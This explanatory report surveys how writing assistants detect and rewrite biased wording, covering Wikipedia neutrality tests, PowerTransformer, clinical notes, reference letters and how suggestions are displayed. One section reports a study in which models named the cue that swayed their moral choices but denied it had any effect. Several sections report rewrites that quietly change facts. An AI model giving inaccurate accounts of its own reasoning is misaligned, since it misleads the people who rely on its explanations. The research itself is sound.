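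Unlike a word list, embeddings can detect warmth in sentences that contain none of the listed words. Their typical error is a score that reflects what a text is about rather than how it treats someone. A plain account of Jennifer's summer job in a hospice, for example, would probably score as warm. A sentence saying that she isn't analytical can also have an embedding similar to that of one saying she is, because the two share most of their words. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) warns of a related problem with sentiment scores, which usually can't distinguish a neutral report of a death from loaded wording about a neutral subject.

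### A language model as judge

A language model reads the text along with a prompt that describes in ordinary prose what counts as biased. A prompt in *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), for example, defines three kinds of stigmatising language in medical notes: blaming patients for their condition, doubting their word, and maligning their character. Under the second definition, a model could flag "the patient claims to be in pain" but accept "the patient claims sick pay". A word list containing "claims" would match both. The model's output may be a yes or no, a score, a marked phrase, an explanation, or all of these. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) has the model identify features of the wording that signal a stereotype, then converts them into a score, so that a person can see where the score came from.

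*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that flags phrases that may be biased and gives each one a type of bias, a severity, an explanation and a replacement. Radwan and colleagues tested two versions on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples from news media. The smaller model found 85% of the biased words and the larger one found 71%, but the smaller one was also more likely to see bias in unbiased text. Its average mark for recognising unbiased text was 3.44 out of 5, against 4.16 for the larger one. Another language model gave these marks, so they are less certain than the word counts. Radwan and colleagues describe the tool as an assistant for human reviewers, not a final authority on fairness.

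Researchers often use one model to rate another's output, and they often don't check those ratings against human ones. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate their memos for warmth and competence bias on a scale from 1 to 5. They call the result exploratory because they did not compare it with human ratings.

A model's rating can also change with the wording of the prompt. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used several models to rate encyclopedia articles on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the subject to strongly biased in favour. After the researchers reworded the prompt, 86% of the ratings stayed the same and about 96% did not switch between favourable and unfavourable. That is consistent enough for comparing two encyclopedias, but some of a writing assistant's flags could still depend on how a developer phrased the instruction.

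A model that checks for biased wording may have stereotypes of its own. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests models with questions about people from different groups. Some of the questions can't be answered from the passage, and the correct response is to say so. Eight models with downloadable weights got an average of 87% of these right when the passage named the group, but only 27% when it hinted at the group through associated characteristics. This is a concern for a hospital or law firm that runs a downloadable model to keep its documents private, since the names and hobbies in a reference letter are the same kind of hint.

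### Why one sentence is rarely enough

The sentence "Jennifer is warm and friendly" may be accurate. A word list will find "warm", an embedding will place the sentence near the concept of warmth, and a language model may flag it as a compliment women often get. But none of these methods can show from the sentence alone whether the writer would have said the same about an equally friendly man, or whether the writer noticed Jennifer's analytical skill and left it out.

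The bias becomes visible only when readers compare descriptions of similar people. Liu and colleagues could make this comparison because they had invented both candidates, Jennifer and John, and given them the same degree, grade average and entrance-test scores. The candidates had different names and different hobbies meant to suggest their gender, such as yoga and pilates for Jennifer and a soccer league for John. If memos about Jennifer emphasize warmth and memos about John emphasize analysis, their qualifications do not explain the difference.

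To make that comparison, a writing assistant in an ordinary office would need other descriptions by the same writer, or at least by the same employer for the same kind of job. It would need some record of what the people had done, to tell whether they were comparable, and it would need to know or guess which groups they belonged to. It would also need a lot of text. Suppose a manager has reviewed five women and five men, and calls four of the women warm but only two of the men. If the manager had handed out the word at random, a gap at least that large in the women's favour would still turn up about one time in four. With fifty women and fifty men and the same proportions, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

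Most assistants see only the open document. An employer's personnel system could compare hundreds of reviews, but it would have to link employees' gender, race or age to everything their managers write, and it would also be keeping a file on the managers. A simpler substitute is to replace a woman's name with a man's and ask a model whether the sentence now reads oddly. This can expose an expectation about men and women in general, but not what the writer has actually said about the men they reviewed.

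Many tests of stereotype detection use sentences that explicitly state the stereotype. *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) defines a stereotype by four parts: a group, an attribute, the relation between them, and the society in which people widely believe it. "Asians are good at math" supplies the first three. The paper distinguishes stereotypes from stereotypical bias, which is judging a person by the group's supposed traits. Someone writing a reference letter for a woman can do that without mentioning women as a group, so a high score on sentences about groups is weak evidence that a detector will work on letters.

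### What the tests have found

Most of these tests report precision, recall, or a combination of the two. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of biased passages that the detector finds. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are.

Shejole and Bhattacharyya's best model reached an F1 of 0.90 for stereotypes on their own test set after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples). A closely related model given only an instruction scored 0.55, and two earlier detectors scored 0.43 and 0.50. One of the earlier detectors had labelled "My dog is cute" a gender stereotype, and the other had labelled "Man went to the mosque" a stereotype. The new detector had the advantage of training on the same kind of material as the test, but even allowing for that, the older ones would be unusable in a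 word processor.

Harmful technical terms seem easier to detect. *An Evaluation of LLMs for Detecting Harmful Computing Terms* (Jacas, Winchester and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 64 terms that earlier work had classed as harmful, such as "blacklist" and "master/slave", each with an example of its use. Gemini Flash 2.0 identified 44 of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37, and RoBERTa, a smaller and older kind of model, only 11. GPT-4 found 35 at first, then 28 and 24 on repeats of the same prompt. These models are now old, and their scores are little guide to how newer ones would perform. Whichever models are used, the test cannot measure false alarms, because every term on the list was supposed to be harmful. A program that flagged every word would have scored 64 out of 64. Some of the terms counted as misses, such as "average user", are also ones that many people would see no need to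 change.

The hospital study by Landi and colleagues is more useful because it included neutral passages. With only a general instruction, Llama 3.3, a large general-purpose model, reached an F1 of 0.34 at sorting passages into stigmatising, flattering and neutral. Specifying which word in the passage to focus on raised this to 0.78, and better instructions with examples raised it to 0.84. GatorTron, a far smaller model trained on clinical text, reached 0.96 after fine-tuning on the New York birth notes. It scored only 0.66 on the Boston notes, which came from emergency and inpatient care, apparently because fine-tuning had fitted it to the way one maternity department writes. The passages were written by clinicians and labelled by other clinicians, and patients might have labelled some of them differently.

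Fine-tuning does not always make a model accurate on a hard task. *Detecting HIV-Related Stigma in Clinical Narratives Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared several models at finding and categorising HIV-related stigma in notes from the University of Florida's health system. The best model, a larger version of GatorTron, scored only 0.62.

### The Wikipedia neutrality study

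Wikipedia has both a detailed written standard and many thousands of decisions by people who apply it, which is rare. Under its neutrality policy, editors should, among other things, avoid stating opinions as facts and prefer nonjudgmental language. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium to label 300 passages, half of them biased, as biased or neutral. The passages came from pairs in the site's history, in which an editor had objected to the first version as biased and rewritten it. Some prompts quoted the policy, and some included ten earlier decisions as examples.

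The best result was 64% of passages classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Quoting the policy to the models made no reliable difference. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral-Medium tended to call passages neutral, so two assistants with the same written rules could have treated the same draft quite differently. The models did best on passages with an obviously subjective word such as "brilliant", but such words also led to errors. When a neutral passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite", GPT-4 treated the insult as the article's own.

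All three models are several generations old, so 64% can't be used to estimate a current model's score. Part of the difficulty would remain, because the answer key is questionable. In one pair, the biased version said that a herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions, and the editor's supposedly neutral version said that it "treats" them, which is a stronger claim. A model that correctly marked the editor's version as biased would have lost a point.

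GPT-4 did better when the researchers told it that a passage was biased and asked for a neutral version. Across 800 rewrites, it removed 79% of the words that the Wikipedia editors had removed (its recall), but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had taken out (its precision). It changed about 14 words per passage, compared with the editors' four, and it added more words than it deleted, while the editors deleted more than they added. In one case the editor deleted only "unfortunately", but GPT-4 revised much of the passage. Telling it to change only what was necessary helped somewhat. With the simpler of two prompting methods, precision rose from 37% to 47%, but recall fell from 77% to 67%.

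Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed rewrites to 147 Americans without saying who had written them. These readers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time, and usually found it more fluent. The extra polish may have influenced them, since better grammar makes a text sound more professional without making it more neutral. They were also ordinary readers, not Wikipedia editors, who would have to check every added word against a source.

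### When most sentences are fine

Half the passages in the Wikipedia test were biased. The share is likely to be far lower in an ordinary report or letter, so a flagged passage there is less likely to be biased.

In a hypothetical set of documents containing 1,000 sentences, 20 are biased. A detector has 90% sensitivity, or recall, so it flags 90% of the biased sentences. It also has 90% specificity, so it leaves 90% of the unbiased ones alone.

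| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not biased | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 flags, 18 (about 16%) are right. A writer who checks the first six will probably find one that is right and five that are wrong, and may then stop checking. If 500 of the 1,000 sentences had been biased, 90% of the same detector's flags would have been right. With only 20 biased sentences, it would need a specificity of about 98% for half of its flags to be right.

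Developers can reduce false flags by showing a warning only when the detector's confidence is high. Wikipedia's Tone Check does this, though it looks for promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective wording and not for stereotypes as such. It uses a small language model of a type called BERT, according to Wikipedia's page *Edit check/Tone Check*. The requirements on Wikimedia Phabricator were that a warning should appear within half a second, and only if the model's confidence was at least 90%. If that confidence is accurate, at least nine warnings in ten should be justified. However, users get no warning about wording that the model flags with lower confidence, which may include most implicit bias.

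Under the test plan for Tone Check, posted on Wikimedia Phabricator, a warning counted as a false alarm if the writer declined to revise and marked it irrelevant. That is reasonable for advertising language, which most people recognise once someone points it out. It would work badly for stereotyped framing, because a manager who sincerely believes "warm" was the right word for Jennifer will mark the warning irrelevant even if the word reflects a stereotype.

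### False alarms on dialect

Detectors also wrongly flag some writers more often than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence on African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. In 2019, Sap and other researchers found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets, and all five classifiers rated tweets in the dialect as abusive more often than tweets in standard American English.

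Some of the problem came from the people who labelled the training examples. They were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. A classifier can similarly learn to treat a word for an identity, such as "gay", as a sign of abuse if the word appears mostly in abusive training examples.

These detectors were built for hate speech, and their figures may not hold for a current language model looking for stereotypes. But any detector trained on people's labels can make the same kind of error, because it can learn the labelers' unfamiliarity with a dialect.

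Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use the writing features in Google Docs and ChatGPT. Participants said that the software failed to recognise common names and expressions from their communities, and some found its corrections hurtful. Many still valued its help in sounding professional. With only 13 participants, most of them under 35, the study can't establish how common these errors are, but it does show why wrongly flagging a community's names or expressions is a more serious error for an assistant meant to reduce bias than wrongly flagging "difficult extraction".

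Overall test results can hide a higher error rate for some groups of writers. Suppose the detector in the illustrative example has a specificity of 90% for most writers but 80% for writers of a particular dialect. In 1,000 sentences by the dialect's writers, it would make 196 wrong flags instead of 98, and only about 8% of its flags would be right. If one user in ten writes in that dialect, and all users write about the same amount, the overall specificity falls only from 90% to 89%. A developer would have to test the dialect separately to notice the difference.

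## How the replacement text is produced

A checker that flags "fireman" can store "firefighter" beside it. A program that corrects framing has to compose new text, because nobody could store a replacement for every sentence in which, for example, a woman daydreams. Ma and colleagues built PowerTransformer to do this in 2020. General language models have since overtaken it, but its parts are easier to inspect than a chatbot's. Portraying someone differently often means reporting different events, a problem that PowerTransformer had and newer methods still have.

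### Masking, training and boosting

Ma and colleagues trained their model to fill in blanks. The obvious way to train such a program is on thousands of biased sentences, each paired with a corrected version, but no such collection existed.

The program looks up a sentence's verbs in the agency lexicon and gives the sentence whichever level (positive, neutral or negative) most of them have. It then masks the verbs at that level, so "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" becomes "Mey (blank) about being a doctor", and adds a token that marks the level of agency the finished sentence should have. The training material included about 10,700 sentences from short everyday stories. For these, the token matched the sentence's original level and the model had to restore the missing verbs, so it learned which verbs go with which token. To rewrite a sentence, the program masks the verbs in the same way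 but adds a different token. With the positive token, the model should fill Mey's blank with something more active than "daydreamed".

A new verb may not fit the rest of the sentence, as in "Mey pursued about being a doctor." Ma and colleagues therefore also trained the model on 45,000 pairs of paraphrases from film and television subtitles. The model received one sentence from each pair with its agency verbs masked, along with the agency level of the other sentence, which it had to produce. This taught it to change the words around a verb as well.

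Training tries to make the sum of two errors as small as possible:

L_joint = L_recon + L_para

L_recon = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, x̂, t)

In the second formula, x₁ to xₙ are the words of the original sentence, x̂ is the masked sentence and t is the target token. The model predicts one word at a time, and p is the probability it gives to the correct next word. A correct word with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. L_para has the same form but uses the words of the paraphrase.

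The target token doesn't always have enough influence, so Ma and colleagues added a boost when the model generates text. At each step a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Boosting raises the scores of words with the target agency first:

P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, t) = softmax(lᵢ + βAw)

Here lᵢ is the list of scores, A is a table of each word's agency, w selects the target level, and β is the strength of the boost.

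Suppose the only candidates are "daydreamed", with a score of 2, and "pursued", with a score of 1. Softmax raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. The results are about 7.39 for "daydreamed" and 2.72 for "pursued", so their probabilities are about 73% and 27%. Adding 2 to the score of "pursued" makes it 3, and e³ is about 20.09, so the probabilities swap. Ma and colleagues used a boost of 5, which would give "pursued" a probability of about 98%. A boost that large can easily outweigh the effect of the rest of the sentence on which word is likely.

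### How well PowerTransformer worked

Ma and colleagues tested versions of the model with parts missing to find out what each part contributed. The first column of figures gives the share of rewrites that reached the target agency. The second gives BERTScore, a similarity score they used to measure how well the rewrites preserved meaning.

| Version | Target agency reached | Similarity to original |
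|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase training only | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase training and boosting | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Joint training | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Joint training and boosting | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Most of the effect came from filling in blanks. Another version was also given a suitable verb from the lexicon, which made the output less fluent without improving its agency. For "After the party I headed home", it produced "after the party i faced home", because "head" and "face" are related in a different sense.

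Ma and colleagues also compared the full PowerTransformer model with two existing methods. One translated each sentence into French and back into English in the desired style. It reached the target agency about as often as PowerTransformer (88% against 86%), but largely by discarding the sentence's meaning. For example, "Darla wanted a soft drink" became "don 't take me a man". The other method adjusted a model's internal state as it generated text, and reached the target only 13% of the time.

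The agency figures are somewhat circular because the same lexicon determined which verbs to mask, which words to boost and whether the result counted as a success. The human ratings are better evidence. Crowdworkers compared pairs of rewrites based on 100 test sentences. They chose PowerTransformer's over every rival's for agency, but preferred the version without boosting for meaning. Given "Allie was failing science class" and a request for more agency, the version without boosting returned the sentence unchanged, while the boosted version changed it to "Allie was taking science class".

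In the film-script test, Ma and colleagues rewrote only the sentences about female characters in 767 scripts, to bring the women's agency closer to the men's. The program, which had no instruction to stop when the two groups were level, overshot. In a statistical model relating characters' gender to their agency, the coefficient for high agency went from 1.2 in the men's favour to 62.6 in the women's. A coefficient that large suggests that a character's gender could almost be predicted from active verbs. Using stronger verbs also couldn't change how often women appeared. On average, 27 narrative passages mentioned a female character and 34 a male one.

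### Asking a general model

Most rewriting now starts with a written instruction to a model. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025), a study of South Asian biases in several languages, used two. The shorter one was to remove bias with only the necessary edits, preserve the meaning, and leave unbiased text alone. The longer one listed the kinds of bias to look for: marital status, number of children, gender and religion. Instructions in English worked better than those in the language of the text, which often produced poor or irrelevant output.

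A prompt can also state a standard in detail. *Artificial Intolerance* gave the model definitions of doubt, blame and maligning to use in rewriting clinical notes, and told it to keep all the objective clinical information. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) limited the edits. Its first prompt let o3-mini, an OpenAI model, replace up to two emotionally charged words per sentence with milder synonyms, and forbade it to delete, add or reorder facts. These limits protect the facts well, but a milder synonym for "daydreamed" wouldn't give Mey any more agency. A second prompt allowed deeper edits and kept the other protections.

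Developers can have the model identify biased wording and explain the problem before correcting it. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025) uses a prompt for crime reporting that has the model analyse a paragraph for racial or religious bias and identify the events, context and statistics the rewrite must keep. The model then rewrites the paragraph and explains how it preserved the facts. An editor can check this explanation, but it comes from the same model that may have made a mistake in the rewrite.

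Some evidence suggests that revising in steps helps. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) had models draft an answer and then revise it using a three-step procedure. Across five tests of bias, the two methods that included this revision ranked first and second on every model. But the models were revising their own answers, and a person's reference letter may be harder to revise without losing something. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' Wikipedia neutrality study, asking GPT-4 to criticise a passage before revising it raised the share of the editors' deletions that it also made from 77% to 89%. However, it also removed more words that the editors had kept.

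For text that the user hasn't written yet, developers can have the model complete sentences with phrases from a bank they supply, as in the Chicago hiring experiment. This gives developers close control over the wording, but a suggested phrase such as "analytical and logical approach" may not be true of the candidate.

The alternative to prompting is further training. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model for rewriting Chinese sentences. Its developers first fine-tuned it on material about gender bias, then used preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs, in this case the less biased one that kept the meaning. Training can convey judgements that are hard to put into an instruction, but a user can read and object to a prompt much more easily than a model's weights.

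### Instructions that make bias worse

Telling a model to avoid bias can increase it. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) had three models write biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters about people of different genders and races. A classifier measured how much more often each text used agentic sentences than communal ones, which are about helping and caring. Wan and Chang then repeated the exercise, adding an instruction to show no bias in agency across gender or race.

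Bias here is the variance between groups, where 0 means that all groups get the same treatment. In reference letters, the instruction raised it from 27.9 to 39.1 for ChatGPT and from 37.5 to 66.9 for Mistral, but lowered it from 40.4 to 29.1 for Llama 3. Because variance squares the differences, Mistral's increase means a typical gap grew by only about a third. Across all three kinds of text, Llama 3 improved a good deal, Mistral got worse and ChatGPT hardly changed.

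With the instruction, the gender bias in ChatGPT's letters fell from 43.6 to 3.2, but their racial bias rose from 8.0 to 51.4. In its reviews of white professors, the instruction turned a gap of 5.6 percentage points in favour of men into one of 16.8 points in favour of women. One likely reason is that the model wrote each text separately, so it could make a letter about a woman more assertive but could not compare it with its letters about men.

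These were small or early models, and they were writing new text. Later studies of other tasks have found similar problems, including with stronger models. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) measured how often swapping signs of prestige between papers changed a model's recommendation. A mild instruction to ignore authority made these changes 3.9 percentage points more common among three frontier models, although the increase was not statistically clear for any single model. A stronger instruction to judge the content helped all eight models, but about 31% of recommendations still changed. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) compared bias in responses to African American English and standard American English. Giving the model a role to play cut the difference from 2.03 to 0.67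 points for Claude Haiku, but increased it from 1.19 to 1.47 for Llama 3.2. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

The model's explanations of its own behaviour are little help in finding such failures. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added cues to moral dilemmas to push models towards or away from an option. In triage decisions where a model already had a clear leaning, cues against that leaning backfired 26.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for cues in its favour. Cues almost never backfired on a set of everyday dilemmas. In 78% of the significant backfires, the model's explanation correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference.

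A developer can avoid some of this by hiding the information that triggers the bias. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers with those they gave without information about race or gender. Telling the models not to discriminate moved their answers further from the blind ones, and sometimes turned a bias in favour of a group into a bias against it. A writing assistant could remove names and pronouns before asking for a rewrite, then put them back. That would limit the model's bias but not the writer's, because a letter that praises someone only for kindness would still do so with the name removed.

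Rewriting can also leave too much stigmatizing language in the text. *Artificial Intolerance* had four models rewrite stigmatizing notes and then choose a treatment based on their own rewrites. This reduced the effect of the stigma less than having them reason longer about the original notes. The researchers conclude that models struggle to spot stigmatizing language even while it influences them. The rewrites may also have lost clinical details, which would affect the choice of treatment too.

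### When a new portrayal changes the facts

Ma and colleagues allowed some change of meaning, because a program that preserved it completely would only paraphrase the bias. They wanted to change the portrayal without unnecessarily changing anything else. That is a sensible aim, but a single verb often conveys both the portrayal and the facts.

A rewrite can reframe a fact, omit it or falsify it. Reframing describes the same facts differently, so both versions are true in the same circumstances. "She received the prize" and "she won the prize" usually differ only in this way. Omission leaves something out, but what remains is true. If Allie was failing science class, "Allie was taking science class" is an omission. The sentence is still true, but the reader no longer learns that she needs help.

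Falsification adds a claim that the original gave no grounds for. When asked to lower the agency in "After the party I headed home", PowerTransformer wrote "after the party i stayed home", which changes what happened. When asked to raise Darla's agency, it changed "wanted a soft drink" to "ordered a soft drink", although she may not have had the money to order one. Such an addition might be true, but the program can't verify it. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) suggests testing for falsification by looking for a situation that the original allows and the rewrite rules out. For example, the rewrite "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor" rules out the possibility, left open by the original, that Mey never acted on her dream.

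A rewrite can even add a stereotype. *ProText* (2026) tested two language models on tasks such as summarising and rewriting, and found them especially prone to assign people a gender when the text hadn't stated one. An assistant rewriting a paragraph about a nurse might add "she".

Asking for small edits doesn't reliably prevent changes of meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares students' revisions of their own essays with revisions by three language models. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, each with feedback from an expert. The models' versions generally moved further from the originals, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct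 the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion. The models had also received the expert's feedback, some of which concerned content, so the instructions partly conflicted. That may explain some added material, but it hardly explains a reversed comparison.

### How much change a text can bear

Fiction can tolerate the most change in meaning because the novelist decides the facts. A novelist who likes "Allie was taking science class" can decide that Allie is doing fine. The rewrite can still damage the story if Allie's mother hires a tutor in the next chapter, because readers won't know why Allie needs one. A novelist may also want a character to be passive.

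Falsifying a reference letter is unacceptable, because the signer vouches for it and other people act on it. *Decoding the Reference Letter*, a training workshop for referees in medicine, notes that directors of training programmes count these letters among the most important factors in choosing whom to interview, and that the letters more often describe men as agentic and women as communal. Changing "helped with the audit" to "led the audit" would correct that imbalance, but it would be false if the applicant only helped. Some omission is normal, since nobody expects a referee to mention every poor mark. But if the draft praises only her kindness, rewording can't produce evidence of ability, and the assistant would do better to ask the writer what the applicant analysed and what came of it.

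A rewrite of a clinical note can't leave out much either. *Artificial Intolerance* pairs "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" with the neutral "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". The neutral version removes the blame, but it also changes "frequently" to "sometimes" and omits that the patient runs out, which the next doctor would want to know. Another pair matches "in our ED frequently" (the emergency department) with a statement that the patient has about 8–10 pain crises a year. A program that started from the stigmatizing note would have to invent that number, which the clinical experts didn't have to do because they wrote the neutral notes first.

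Even guidance for clinicians can obscure a fact. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) recommends "She is not tolerating oxygen" over "She is refusing to wear oxygen". That is a good correction if the mask makes her panic. But if she has understood the treatment and decided against it, "refusing" records her decision, while the kinder "not tolerating" makes her sound less able to decide than she is.

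Clinicians keep many of the words that checkers flag. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* compared AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians finalised. It counted terms such as "declined" and "failure" as stigmatizing, though they may simply record a patient's choice or a diagnosis. Clinicians removed at least one such term from 23% of the draft sections that contained any, and added one to about 8% of those that contained none. Some clinicians probably overlooked the stigma, but others will have needed the word.

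Reframing a news report, for example by changing "claimed" to "said", is usually acceptable, but whether a detail can be omitted depends on the story. A suspect's religion is irrelevant to most burglaries, but a report on an attack with a religious motive would make little sense without it. *Neutralizing the Narrative* prompts the model to keep "verified facts", but a model given only one paragraph has no way to identify which facts the reporter has verified.

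### Why similarity scores miss the difference

PowerTransformer has a seemingly reassuring average score of 0.96 for meaning preservation, measured with BERTScore, which *BERTScore* (2019) introduced. BERTScore compares embeddings of words in their context. It matches each word in one sentence with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities, then repeats this in the other direction and combines the two averages.

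The two sentences about Allie share four of their five words. If each of those matches scored 1, and the pair "failing" and "taking" scored an invented 0.8, the average would be (4 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.96. This average gives "failing", the word that tells the reader how Allie is doing, the same weight as "was".

A score of 0.96 also doesn't mean that 96% of the meaning survived. According to the software's download page, PyPI's *BERTScore*, good and bad examples can get very similar scores. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, crowdworkers marked 63% of the French back-translation method's output as gibberish, but the output still scored 0.83. PowerTransformer scored 0.96 both with and without boosting, although the crowdworkers thought the version without boosting preserved meaning better.

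BERTScore can also miss a reversal of cause and effect. In an example from *MindCopilot* (2026), an improvement enables a model to grow in one sentence, and the growth causes the improvement in the other. The pair gets a high BERTScore because both sentences mention the same things.

How strictly human raters judge a rewrite depends on their instructions. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) told raters to accept minor additions and omissions. Its guidelines give an example of preserved meaning in which a seminar "inspired" a woman and gave her confidence in the first sentence, while in the second she felt motivated after a "woman-to-woman seminar". The second sentence omits the confidence and adds a detail about the seminar. Those rules may be fine for a study of gendered wording, but a high rating under them wouldn't show that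 a reference letter was still accurate.

Language models can also act as judges, and they detect large errors. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) had models draw conclusions from summaries of medical studies, then repeated the task with the studies' claims negated. A panel of language models scored the results against the published conclusions, and the average score for one system, Gemini Flash 2.5, fell from 3.16 to 1.01 out of 5 when the claims were negated.

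Such judges can still miss a smaller change when the text around it has also changed. Kaliutau altered one claim in each of 80 passages, for example by changing "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether the new passage preserved the meaning of the original. In one condition the other sentences stayed the same, and in another a model had reworded them. Rewording raised the judges' approval rate for the false version by 23 to 60 percentage points. In one reworded passage, DeepSeek flagged a change from "often" to "always" but classed it as minor and approved the passage.

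Giving the judges a short checklist, which covered every factual claim along with qualifications, negation, frequency and cause, reduced these false approvals by 24 to 76 points. Three of the four judges then approved at most one altered passage each, but the fourth still approved 19 of 80. The study did not test how often the checklist leads judges to reject a good paraphrase. This matters because an assistant that rejected every new portrayal as a change of meaning would be useless for correcting bias. For claims that matter, Kaliutau recommends showing the original wording next to the edited sentence so that a person can compare them.

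## How suggestions are shown to the writer

A writing assistant can present a correction in several ways. Kaliutau recommends showing the old wording beside the new. The method affects whether the writer notices the correction, who chooses the words, and whether the writer can go back to the original.

Suppose a manager writes in a performance review, "Dana was lovely with the client during the outage and helped get the system running again." The manager knows that Dana found the fault herself but hasn't thought to say so. An assistant could deal with the manager's sentence in five ways, described here from most to least noticeable.

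### Flags with an explanation

The writer can open a flag to read the reason for it and any suggested replacement. The text changes only if the writer accepts a replacement or edits it.

Word marks inclusiveness suggestions with a purple squiggly line, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Word ‘Woke’ Settings Explained*. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Check grammar, spelling, and more in Word* explained that right-clicking an underlined phrase shows the suggestion and commands to ignore it once, stop checking for that issue, or see more information. If the writer chooses to ignore an issue once, Word flags it again after they close and reopen the document.

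Office Watch found that Word didn't flag capitalised words, such as "Postman Pat", or anything inside double quotation marks. Skipping quotations is reasonable because a manager can't change what a client said, but the manager still chooses whether to quote a client calling Dana "a lovely girl" in Dana's review.

A useful flag on the sentence about Dana would highlight "lovely" and "helped", with a note that the sentence describes her manner more than her work and a question about what she did to fix the system. The question might prompt the manager to add that Dana found the fault, a detail the assistant could not have supplied.

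### Rewrites on request

A rewrite on request starts when the writer selects a sentence and asks for another version. Word used to offer alternatives when users right-clicked a selected sentence. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would stop supporting this feature after October 1, 2025, and directed users to Copilot, its AI assistant. In Copilot, the writer highlights the text, asks for a rewrite, and reviews the result before applying it. The writer can also describe the changes they want in ordinary language.

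If the manager asked for a less stereotyped version, an assistant might write, "Dana handled the client well during the outage and got the system running again." Because the whole sentence is new, the manager could easily miss that "helped get" has become "got". The stronger claim is true of Dana, but it was a guess. A preview lets the manager compare the two versions, and the undo command can restore the old one after the change.

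### Autocomplete suggestions

With autocomplete, the manager types "During the outage, Dana", and the assistant offers "diagnosed the fault and restored the system", often in grey text ahead of the cursor. The manager can press a key to insert the phrase or type something else to dismiss it.

The manager can delete the phrase later but has no original sentence to restore, and may never know what they would have written alone. They also can't see the reason for the suggestion, because the phrase looks the same whether a developer chose it to counter a stereotype or the model simply gave it a high probability.

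### Automatic replacement

An assistant can change the text without asking, as Gmail's autocorrect does with spelling. Google's *Fix spelling & grammar as you type in Gmail* explains that a dashed line appears briefly under the corrected word, and that the writer can click the word to undo the change. A similar tool for biased wording might turn "lovely" into "professional" while a manager writing a review types the rest of the sentence. If the manager missed the dashed line, they would sign a review containing a word they hadn't chosen. Word's inclusiveness checks, by contrast, only make suggestions.

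Grammarly's *Earnings for earrings* (2022), a post about developing the company's autocorrect, explains why automatic replacement puts more responsibility on the developer. A spelling checker can list several options without high confidence in any of them, because the writer chooses. With autocorrect, the company chooses, and the post says "we are to blame" if the choice is wrong.

Autocorrect can also introduce bias. In one of Grammarly's tests, the model corrected "his booke" to "his book" but "her booke" to "her bloke". At first, swapping a male pronoun for a female one changed the result in 7% of test cases. The engineers had chosen ambiguous misspellings on purpose, so this was not the error rate in everyday writing. They fixed some bugs, gave the model more information about typing errors, balanced the male and female examples, and corrected how the software classified pronouns. Together,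 these changes reduced the measured bias by 98%.

Replacing stereotyped framing automatically would be harder than correcting spelling. When someone types "booke", the software only has to find the word they had in mind, but a manager who types "lovely" has already written the word they meant.

### A model whose ordinary output follows a standard

A correction is hardest to notice when the model makes it while composing the text. Suppose the manager gives a chatbot a few notes about Dana and asks for a paragraph. It returns, "Dana led the response to the outage, restoring service while keeping the client informed." The model's training or its developer's instructions may have favoured this wording over a sentence about how lovely she was, but nothing on the screen shows this. The manager can edit the paragraph or ask for another, but can't undo a correction without knowing there was one.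 If the manager had pasted in the original sentence, it would still be in the conversation.

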